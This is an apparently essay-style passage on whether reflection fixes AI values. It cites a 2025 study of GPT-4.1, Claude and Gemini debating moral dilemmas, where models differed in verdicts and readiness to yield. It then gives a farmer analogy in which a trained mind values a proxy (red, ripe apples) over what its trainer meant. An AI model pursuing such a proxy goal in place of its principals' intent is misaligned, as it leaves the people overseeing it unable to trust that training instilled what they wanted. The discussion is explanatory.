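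Discussion between models is a limited test of reflection. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 everyday moral dilemmas in pairs, for up to four rounds. Most pairs agreed at once, but the models' initial verdicts differed. GPT-4.1 initially cleared the person describing the dilemma of blame in 79% and 85% of cases in its two pairings, compared with about 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini. The models also differed in how readily they revised their verdicts, so agreement after a debate may come from either a better argument or one model's greater readiness to give way.

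The standards also come from a mind's design and training, so the original problem applies to them too. Red, ripe apples earn the same points whichever of the four standards a mind would use to reflect. If the farmer wants Mind B to start valuing ripe fruit after reflection, she first has to get it to care about what she meant, and training it on more red, ripe apples won't do that.
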